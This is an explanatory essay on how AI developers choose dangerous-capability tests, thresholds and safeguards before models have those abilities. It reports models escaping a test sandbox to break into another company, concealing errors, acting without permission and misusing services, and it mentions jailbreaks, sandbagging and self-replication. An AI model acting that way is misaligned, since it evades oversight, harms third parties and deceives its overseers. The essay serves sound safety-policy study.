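# Setting safety tests for AI capabilities that do not yet exist

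## Why the tests are written before the capability exists

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems or automating AI research. Most of the large developers have also published rules about what they will do if a test finds such an ability. They choose the test, the result that counts as dangerous and the measures that must follow before their own models have the ability, and sometimes years before any model does. The people who write the rules therefore have to describe abilities that no model has shown, and most of them work for companies that could lose money if a test result forces a halt.

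An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Evaluating a finished model is fairly routine. Evaluators give the model tasks, score the answers, compare the scores with those of human experts or older models, and write harder tasks if the first ones are too easy. But scores alone are not enough to determine whether an ability is dangerous. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction from a Washington think tank, recommends measuring how far a model moves a particular actor towards a particular harm. This depends on what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes, and which physical obstacles remain. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment changes very little for a novice, who still has no centrifuges, but it may make some difference to a state that already runs a civilian nuclear industry.

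Someone writing a test for a model that nobody has built cannot try the tasks on that model, and so cannot find out whether they are too easy or irrelevant. Nor do they know what form the ability will take. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes language models as "essentially chat interfaces" in September 2023, when the company wrote its first set of rules. By the time of the third version, they could browse the web, run code and carry out long sequences of actions on their own. Questions written for a chat interface don't reveal much about a model that can operate a computer.

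### The if-then commitment

Most developers have adopted if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, the company will have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if they are not. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the harm a capable model could do, such as restricted access or filters against misuse. The capability threshold is the level of ability named in the "if". A 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, written by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through one example in detail.

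The example concerns a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that gave patient, interactive advice would extend the expertise to anyone with access. The threshold, which the primer calls a "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The notes specify that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant training, and that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. The primer does not define how much damage counts as catastrophic, but it offers the deaths and economic losses of Covid-19 as one point of reference.

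The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice. This is hard because users have repeatedly found jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to drop its refusals. The company must also protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training. A company that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it.

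These burdens don't apply to models below the threshold, which explains much of the idea's appeal. Someone who expects a model to cross the threshold next year and someone who thinks none ever will can agree on the same commitment, because the second person expects it to require little beyond the testing.

### Why the "if" comes first

Safeguards take months to build. In October 2024 Anthropic described the filters and access controls for its next tier of protection as still under development, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). It activated that tier in May 2025, about seven months later and some twenty months after its first policy had defined it. A narrower project took about as long. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would be at least as good as the combined efforts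 of the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October, which was ahead of schedule.

A dangerous capability can arrive faster than that. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own rules (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. A developer that started on its safeguards at the first announcement would have had less than four weeks. OpenAI had begun tightening security earlier, during Astra's development, and could do so because the level was already written down.

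The other reason to write the tests first is that people may be tempted to fit them to a finished model. Once a model is waiting for release, everyone involved knows which definition of "dangerous" would let it through. A definition written before the model existed was at least not originally written to justify releasing it.

Companies can still change the definition later, and have done so as their models neared the threshold. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter tier, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the tier's security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. OpenAI was rewriting its rules in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed thresholds in a document that largely dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Neither change proves bad faith. OpenAI presented its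 rewrite as part of a general tightening, and a three-year-old description of a future model may be wrong. An advance commitment does not stop a company from moving the threshold, but it lets outsiders see when the threshold moved and by how much.

The Carnegie primer concedes that writing commitments early has drawbacks: they may come to look ill-conceived, and the worst risks may be ones that nobody has yet thought of. It answers that many dangers call for the same safeguards, so strong security for model weights would help even against a threat nobody foresaw. This argument supports choosing safeguards early better than it supports choosing the tests that trigger them, because security protects against an unforeseen danger only if a foreseen one, or plain prudence, has already led the company to install it. Anthropic defined its nearer safety levels in detail and left the later ones largely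 blank until it knew more. That is sensible, but the company will write the later definitions when its models are closer to meeting them and more revenue depends on the wording.

### From one company's policy to law

A safety framework is a developer's published account of its thresholds, tests and responses. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind then published its Frontier Safety Framework.

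Governments took up the idea in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to publish frameworks that state when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point, according to the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies joined later. The promise was voluntary, and METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories with no published framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

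Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy by March 2025, and the number was unchanged in December, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies' contents.

| Element | Policies that contain it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 | none |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | none |
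| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Effort to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

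Every policy has a procedure for revising it, but a quarter of them have no capability threshold, the "if" in an if-then commitment. Only six contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. These counts cover what the companies wrote, not whether they followed it. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

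Legislators have since begun to require such documents. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework and follow it, New York and Illinois have taken up similar schemes, and the European Union's code of practice calls for at least one risk level that the model has not yet reached. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, traces the Californian approach to an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. The California law leaves the design of the thresholds and tests largely to the companies, which hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies powers to check their claims.

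Test results appear in other documents. A system card is a developer's account of the tests on one model, usually including its judgment of whether the model has crossed a threshold. A risk report is a company's account of the risks from all its models over a period. Anthropic introduced these reports in 2026 and plans to publish one every three to six months.

### Seven links and two difficulties

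For a feared harm to change a release plan, someone has to name the harm, describe a scenario in which a model contributes to it, set the capability threshold at which the scenario becomes realistic, build a test for that capability, leave a margin for error and delay, decide what the results mean, and carry out the response.

One difficulty throughout this work is that nobody knows what form the capabilities will take or when they will appear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The people who built that environment had underestimated what the models could do.

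The other difficulty is that incentives run against guardrails. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, as described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, and a bad result is expensive for them. OpenAI's response to the events of that summer included a two-week pause in part of its training, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 percent. The difficulties enter at each link:

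1. Harm: a danger that nobody has imagined gets no test, and a company gains little by lengthening the list of things that could stop its product.
2. Scenario: the authors have to guess who would misuse a future model and how, and the narrower their guess, the fewer results will count against a release.
3. Capability threshold: the authors put the dangerous level into words before anyone has seen it, and loose words leave the company room to decide later.
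4. Test: evaluators build tasks for the kind of model they expect, under pressure to keep the tests cheap and quick enough for a launch schedule.
5. Margin: its proper size depends on how fast models will improve, which nobody can forecast well, and a wider margin brings the cost of safeguards forward.
6. Decision: results from a new kind of model are often ambiguous, and the people who interpret them usually work for the company that wants to release it.
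7. Response: engineers have to design safeguards against abilities they have not yet met, and if the safeguards are late, the remaining option is delay, the one that costs the company most.

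## Choosing which future capabilities to test for

Nobody can test a future model for everything it might be able to do, so developers begin with harms and work back to abilities. They borrowed this method, called threat modelling, from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts name a harm and an actor who might want to cause it, then list the steps the actor would have to complete. They find the step that stops the actor today, work out what a model would have to do to get the actor past it, and choose that ability to test for.

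### One path worked through

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) considers an attack on a water or power company by one of its software developers, who has no security training. He has a login and some idea of how the company's systems fit together. To do serious damage, he must get from his own computer to the critical servers and run destructive code there before the company's security software stops him.

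He can already program, so a model that writes ordinary code helps him little. He doesn't need help studying the company from outside either. He lacks a way to move from machine to machine inside the network (lateral movement) while still being able to run his code. An evaluator worried about him should test whether a model can help him do this.

The answer changes with the attacker. An outsider would first have to find a way in, so an AI's ability to research a target and break into it becomes worth testing. A professional who can already do all of this might gain only speed, and the worrying ability in that case would be running hundreds of attacks at once. Gekker and colleagues look for abilities that remove a bottleneck, do the hardest part of the work or greatly increase its scale.

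Analysts can also start from what models do well and ask how someone might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends combining the two approaches. Both have little evidence to draw on. Nuclear engineers can estimate risks from records of how often components fail, but nobody has such records for AI-assisted attacks. Analysts rely instead on expert surveys, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies, and most of their estimates are qualitative.

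### From many paths to a short list

Threat modelling produces more paths than any company could test. The author of the Carnegie primer, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that companies had published their capability thresholds without explaining how they chose them. He proposed five criteria for choosing such thresholds, or "tripwires":

1. A model with the capability would, if widely released without safeguards, add to the risks that society already faces.
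2. The safeguards may be hard to build. If a quick, cheap measure would remove the danger, a company can simply take it as soon as the danger looks possible.
3. Without the safeguards, there is a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion, or at least a nontrivial likelihood of damage above $100 billion.
4. The description is precise enough to guide the design of tests, up to the hardest test that anyone could run in practice.
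5. The capability might emerge fairly soon.

Under the damage criterion, Karnofsky counts only the damage that remains likely after society has had a chance to adapt, which excludes a good deal. For example, a model that is very useful for fraud would cause some early losses, but banks would respond by spending more on detection, perhaps using the same sort of AI.

To judge what might come soon, he mostly considers abilities that some human experts already have. He pictures the model as a remote worker who can converse, write code and use the internet but can't turn up in person. This keeps the list short and helps avoid pure speculation, but it makes abilities unlike any human's harder to include. His six candidates are as follows.

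| Tripwire capability | Karnofsky's case for high damage |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Plausibly trillions of dollars, judging by Covid-19 |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological weapons programme to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | Potentially worse than a natural pandemic |
| Raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Hard to estimate, and probably weaker than for some of the others |
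| Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities | Plausibly tens of billions of dollars a year, but again probably weaker |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper for each person persuaded | Hard to quantify, and includes damage to elections |
| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or otherwise greatly speeding up AI progress | Speculative and debatable, with stakes that some put as high as extinction |

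Karnofsky calls this a sketch, and the support for it is informal, consisting of conversations with company teams, government institutes and subject experts, followed by rough damage estimates. None of the threat models behind it had yet led to a detailed public report. Some of the danger also depends on factors outside AI. For example, expert advice on using dangerous material would be much less useful to an amateur if effective controls on DNA synthesis kept him from getting it. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His list covers only fields that earlier company frameworks and testing efforts had already covered.

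### Starting from the decision

Karnofsky asks which capabilities would justify expensive precautions. Gekker and colleagues, who design tests at the firm Pattern Labs, begin by asking who will use the result and what that person has to decide. In their example, an official must decide whether to permit a model's release. She is concerned with the next year and her own jurisdiction's infrastructure, and she will have experts to interpret the scores. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the tests don't need a nuclear scenario.

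The evaluators choose the attacker, the critical ability and the threshold only after this. For the insider at the water company, they suggest a threshold of producing code that moves through the network and causes damage 10 percent of the time. They want experts to settle any disagreement about such a threshold while designing the test, because a disagreement that starts after the results are in does much more harm.

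Their requirements for the test itself also follow from the decision. The tasks should be realistic and absent from the model's training data, and it should be clear how difficult they are relative to the threshold. The scoring should suit the decision and measure partial progress. The ability being tested also has to be defined narrowly enough for the score to be meaningful. "Writing malware" and "writing code that evades the three most common detection products" are different abilities, and a score on the first may be weak evidence of the second. Developers have often used puzzles from CSAW, a public hacking competition, to measure cyber ability. Some of those puzzles test general computer science, such as searching a maze, so a model could improve on them without becoming more useful to an attacker.

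This method works best when the decision is near and well defined. A company writing rules for models several generations away knows much less about what it will have to decide and whom the decision will concern. As partial protection, Gekker and colleagues advise estimating how long a set of tests will remain useful and varying the tasks in case abilities advance unevenly. They present all of this as practitioners' advice, which nobody has yet validated by experiment.

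### What the companies track

By June 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum had a framework covering at least two of three fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third field includes both models that automate AI research and models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Despite this overlap, the criteria for including a danger differ. The table compares Karnofsky's criteria with the Forum's and those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

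| Criterion | Karnofsky | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible path to the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds to existing risks | Yes | Yes, compared with the tools of about 2021 | Yes |
| Severity | Over $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on likelihood | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars |
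| Sudden or irreversible | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Testable | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Hard to guard against | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Likely fairly soon | Yes | Not required | Not required |

A wave of cyberattacks costing $50 billion would be severe enough for the Forum but might fall short of OpenAI's bar. It makes sense for a rule that depends on tests to require that a danger be testable, but this requirement has no bearing on how bad the danger is. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from the categories it tracks to a reserve list, citing the physical obstacles to building a weapon and the impossibility of studying the subject fully outside a classified setting. Yet it also expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe, and promised to prioritise research on them.

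After that revision, OpenAI had three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, three months before it announced the present rewrite, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims that its developers did not intend. However, a model rated "High" in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about this cyber threshold and points out that no other category triggers the safeguards. A "High" rating for self-improvement, for instance, requires only security controls. OpenAI also suggested a report on misalignment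 safeguards for any model rated "High" or above in any category, but listed it as a potential response under a reserve category that it had not finished developing. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has demanded stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training since the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic made a different choice about cyber. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy deferred a threshold for cyber operations, and version 3.0, from February 2026, has no cyber category. Deferring cyber was defensible at the end of 2024 because Karnofsky himself thought the case for catastrophic damage was weaker there. It became harder to defend in August 2026, when Constantin reported that OpenAI's Astra had neared a critical cyber threshold. Anthropic still runs cyber tests, but without a threshold written in advance, outsiders can't tell which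 score would have changed the company's decision.

### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in the same April 2025 revision. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", citing its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as laws on tracing the origin of AI-made content. The company said it would handle the rest through its usage rules, including restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

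The strength of this argument depends on how one counts harm to an election. A manipulated vote has no death toll and no agreed dollar value, so a definition based on deaths and dollars tends to exclude it, however large the effect. Karnofsky had faced the same problem four months earlier but kept persuasion on his list, partly because it can be tested concretely. One group of volunteers would get conventional campaign material and another would have an AI-led conversation, and testers would then compare the cost per changed vote.

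He also saw a weakness in relying on usage rules. If the rules forbid political persuasion, the people who benefit most from a persuasive model are those willing to break the rules or steal the model. Allowing everyone to use the model for political persuasion would remove that advantage, but could make it easier to turn wealth into political power. He also thought that cheap professional persuasion might be an early sign of a worse danger, a model that can talk a company's own staff out of their precautions. OpenAI continues to study persuasion, but its 2025 framework sets no level of persuasive ability that would trigger safeguards.

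### The capability that nobody listed

All these lists start from harms that somebody has already described, so they omit any harm that depends on an ability nobody has imagined. A longer list can cover more of the known harms, but it has the same limit. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) repeat a warning from earlier research that catalogues of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness. They also find that company frameworks focus on what a model can do and cover less systematically where it runs and what it can access.

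A list of capabilities can also miss dangers that arise from a combination of factors. CSIS describes the Hugging Face break-in as an early case in which strong abilities and loss of control multiplied each other's risk. OpenAI had anticipated much the same combination. In the cyber section of its April 2025 framework, it warned that models able to work autonomously for long periods and get around monitoring or sandboxing (isolation from other systems) could compromise its ability to track all its other risks. But it had placed long-range autonomy on the reserve list, without a separate threshold, so the framework did not specify how much autonomy was too much.

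One partial answer is to probe without a particular harm in mind. Safety engineers do this by going through a system part by part and asking what would happen if there were more of something, less of it or none, or if it came at the wrong time. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such structured methods suit bounded, predictable systems better than general-purpose models. Developers can also use models to search. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. This may reveal a route that no engineer had considered, but the people running the exercise have already chosen escape as the harm to look for. Probing also detects a new ability only after a model has it.

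Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody was looking for. According to LBCI's *أوبن إيه آي تتعهد بكشف انحرافات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, OpenAI has adopted a scheme for disclosing unexpected behaviour before it has found the cause or a remedy. The first six cases included models that acted without permission, concealed errors and used online services in unauthorised ways. OpenAI cautioned that these were individual cases and did not necessarily reflect how often such things happen. Many public incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which favour events that attract attention over those that are most likely or most severe. Reports are most useful when a small accident comes before a large one, so they help least with sudden, irreversible harms, which OpenAI and the Forum say belong in a framework.

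OpenAI uses a reserve list, which it calls Research Categories, to track suspected dangers while researchers work out how to measure them. The list includes nuclear weapons, long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, the undermining of safeguards, and a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Such a list cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and a company can leave an awkward subject on it indefinitely.

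Revisions can add a danger once evidence of it appears, if they happen often enough. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the April 2025 changes were OpenAI's first since December 2023. The rewrite that Constantin described came another sixteen months later. New models arrive much more often. Revisions can also remove dangers, and the update that created the reserve list removed persuasion.

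Another approach is to test for an ability that would lead to others. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* argues that if a model can automate AI research, its developer may no longer be able to give strong assurances that the model won't acquire other dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky similarly treats AI research as an early indicator of research ability in other fields. A threshold for automated AI research can therefore cover some dangers that nobody has named. It would miss a narrow system that is dangerous in one field but useless for AI research, such as a specialised tool for designing biological molecules. Karnofsky left such tools off his list.

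## Setting the level at which a capability counts as dangerous

Once a company has chosen an ability to test for, it has to decide how much of that ability is too much. A model that explains laboratory methods well helps students, vaccine researchers and, to some degree, the rare person who wants to make a weapon. A rule against any such help would block every capable model, so the company's safety framework needs a measurable limit.

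### Four kinds of threshold

Companies and regulators have tried four units.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Arithmetic operations used to train the model | The EU AI Act's line for "systemic risk", at 10²⁵ operations | Small models with dangerous abilities |
| Capability | What the model can do | Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | Who has access, how many people want to misuse it, how well society can defend itself |
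| Outcome | Whether the model would make a named catastrophe possible | Meta's framework of February 2025 | Routes to catastrophe for which nobody wrote a scenario |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | US aviation's limit on failures that prevent a safe landing, one in a billion per flight-hour | Little in principle, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI |

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, so a compute threshold gives the earliest warning. It is also the crudest of the four, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same computing power, and a large model may be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends compute thresholds at best as a first filter to pick out models for closer study.

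Most companies use capability thresholds because evaluators can test what a model does more easily than they can estimate its effect on the world. But two models with the same score may pose very different dangers if one is free to download and the other is available only to fifty vetted customers, and capability thresholds don't account for this difference. Outcome thresholds measure harm more directly, since evaluators ask whether the model would let someone carry out a particular attack, but realistic attack scenarios are hard to write and test.

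Older industries commonly use risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Between two such limits, regulators commonly require the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Aviation regulators can use such numbers because they have the failure records that AI companies lack.

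### Working back from an acceptable risk

A capability threshold does not show how much risk a company is willing to accept from a model just below it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that a company, or preferably a regulator, first set a limit on risk, called a risk threshold. The limit might be that the likelihood of criminals using the system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Analysts then use threat modelling to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The company adopts that level as its capability threshold and tests its models against it. The risk threshold thus helps to set the capability threshold, which the company then uses for most day-to-day decisions.

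One advantage of stating limits in expected deaths or dollars is that a company can compare them across risks. A company that sets its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may be strict about one and lax about the other without noticing. Another advantage, shared with any advance commitment, is that the company sets its limit before it has a finished model to sell. Analysts using this method must also consider how likely a disaster is. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting thresholds seemed to ask mainly whether a capability could possibly lead to one. This can make thresholds too strict, since the people who would misuse the model may be few or unable to get it.

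The main objection is that the estimates are poor. Records are lacking, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might want to attack. A fixed limit makes it harder to argue that a high risk is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking each to estimate only one stage of an attack, which makes it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate.

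They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions for now, but not determine them. For example, a company might find that its capability threshold allows more risk than its stated limit, and keep the threshold anyway because it distrusts the estimate. That is reasonable while the estimates are this weak, but it lets a company discard any estimate it dislikes.

How strict a limit is also depends on which hazards and what period it covers. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. A company that applied the combined limit to each hazard separately would triple the permitted risk. Similarly, a limit on harm within twelve months of release would suit the business calendar but could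 exclude harm from a weapons project that takes several years.

### A formula and an invented example

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn this approach into numbers that outsiders could audit. They did the work in a research training programme, with a coordinator from the French AI safety centre CeSIA. For each route by which someone might misuse a model, they calculate:

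Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They make the calculation once for a world without AI and once for a world with the model. The difference is the harm that AI adds. They then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the model is released, because a model that anyone can download gives attackers more opportunities than one that stays inside the company.

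Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt a type of attack 2,000 times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $20 million of harm. The expected harm without AI is $400 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 4 percent and changes nothing else, the expected harm rises to $1.6 billion. The model therefore adds $1.2 billion of expected harm a year, which is over the limit if the company has set it at $1 billion.

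The verdict is much less certain than the arithmetic, because the inputs are uncertain. If the number of attempts, the rise in the success rate and the harm per success could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the added harm could be anywhere from about $44 million, if all three estimates are too high, to about $32 billion, if all three are too low. Errors in separate estimates often partly cancel out, but the range remains wide. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each threefold range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the 90 percent range for the added harm still runs from about $180 million to $8 billion, and the limit is well inside it.

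The release factor can also change the result. If the company argues that its identity checks prevent half of the misuse, the central estimate falls to $600 million and the model passes. A company that wanted to release the model could therefore get it to pass by being optimistic about the identity checks, without disputing anything about the model's abilities.

### Why small gains multiply

The chance of success in the formula usually depends on a series of steps, each of which the attacker must complete. If an attack has five steps and he has a 50 percent chance at each, given that he has completed the ones before, the whole attack succeeds 3 percent of the time. If a model raises his chance at every step to 70 percent, the attack succeeds 17 percent of the time, more than five times as often. An evaluator who tested only one step would see a rise from 50 to 70 percent and might not be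 alarmed.

The same arithmetic can also show a small increase in risk. A model that helps with one of the five steps raises the overall chance from 3.1 to 4.4 percent. If one step depends on equipment that the model can't supply, and the attacker's chance of completing it stays at 5 percent, then the same improvement at the other four raises the overall chance from 0.3 to 1.2 percent. That is still nearly a fourfold increase, so the model could exceed a threshold stated as a ratio without exceeding one stated as an added chance. Koessler and colleagues prefer the added chance, pointing out that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from sharks.

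A hard step keeps an attacker's overall chance of success low only if there is no way around it. An attacker who tries three independent routes past a step, each with a 20 percent chance of working, has a 49 percent chance of getting past it. Anterola and colleagues warn that analysts who consider only one route will underestimate the danger.

### The cyber calculation

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an earlier estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For instance, they attribute $80 billion to phishing for passwords, based on 80 million attempts a year, a 10 percent success rate and $10,000 of harm per success.

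They then estimate how much harm would be added by a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to some users in April 2026. They assume 20 percent more phishing attempts, of which 12 percent succeed, and get $19.2 billion of added harm. The estimated total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through the company's servers, but it is very different under other release conditions.

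| Release condition | Exposure, relative to public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weights free to download | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The exposure for vetted customers varies so much because petty criminals rarely pass identity checks, while a hostile state can set up a convincing company. Anterola and colleagues use a threshold of $1 billion, taken from state laws that define a catastrophe. To get below it, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. They present this as a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing vetted-access scheme meets it.

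They acknowledge that the success rates, numbers of attempts and release factors are their own assumptions, made before any measurement, and that they chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion. They also left out AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the less skilled attackers, the total would fall to about $31 billion. They make a strong claim only about public access, where the harm stays above $1 billion across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime.

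Even that claim has two weaknesses. First, about $50 billion of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, and the calculation gives almost the same $50 billion for a model that cannot complete a sophisticated attack. By this measure, less capable models would also have been far over the limit. Second, California's $1 billion limit applies to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones.

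Other choices push the estimate down. The calculation counts only the extra attempts that AI makes possible, while the general formula also counts any improvement in criminals' existing attempts. If existing phishers reached the same 12 percent success rate, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. For attacks on large companies' networks, Anterola and colleagues take a success rate of 60 percent from a simulation, but they get 8.4 percent when they multiply the probabilities of the attack's steps, as in the example above. They acknowledge this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

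Perhaps for these reasons, they propose a threshold that does not depend on the dollar figure. It would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network using at most 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). No model from before 2026 had managed this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six.

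To guard against a single lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This doesn't work, because the lower end of the kind of interval they chose is above zero after one success, however many runs fail. So one completed attack would be enough to meet the rule, and an evaluator who made more runs would be more likely to see one.

### What the companies' wording has in common

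The results of April 2026 show why the wording matters. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 at the "High" level of its framework and introduced safeguards to match. Mythos Preview performed better on the same simulation, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' thresholds, in versions dating from April 2026 or earlier, and the table paraphrases them. "Uplift" means how much better people do with the model than without it.

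| Company | Cyberattacks | Known biological weapons | More advanced biological threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Significant help to groups such as expert teams, with potential damage far beyond Covid-19 |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Uplift to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None |
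| OpenAI | "High": removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack | "High": meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | "Critical": helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work unaided |

In cyber, DeepMind defines its threshold by harm and OpenAI defines its by ability, so a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without crossing DeepMind's threshold, for example if few criminals could get access to it. In biology, the companies agree much more closely about novices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) had already found this agreement among six of the Forum's members. It also found that all six qualified the uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material",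 and that nobody had defined how much uplift that meant.

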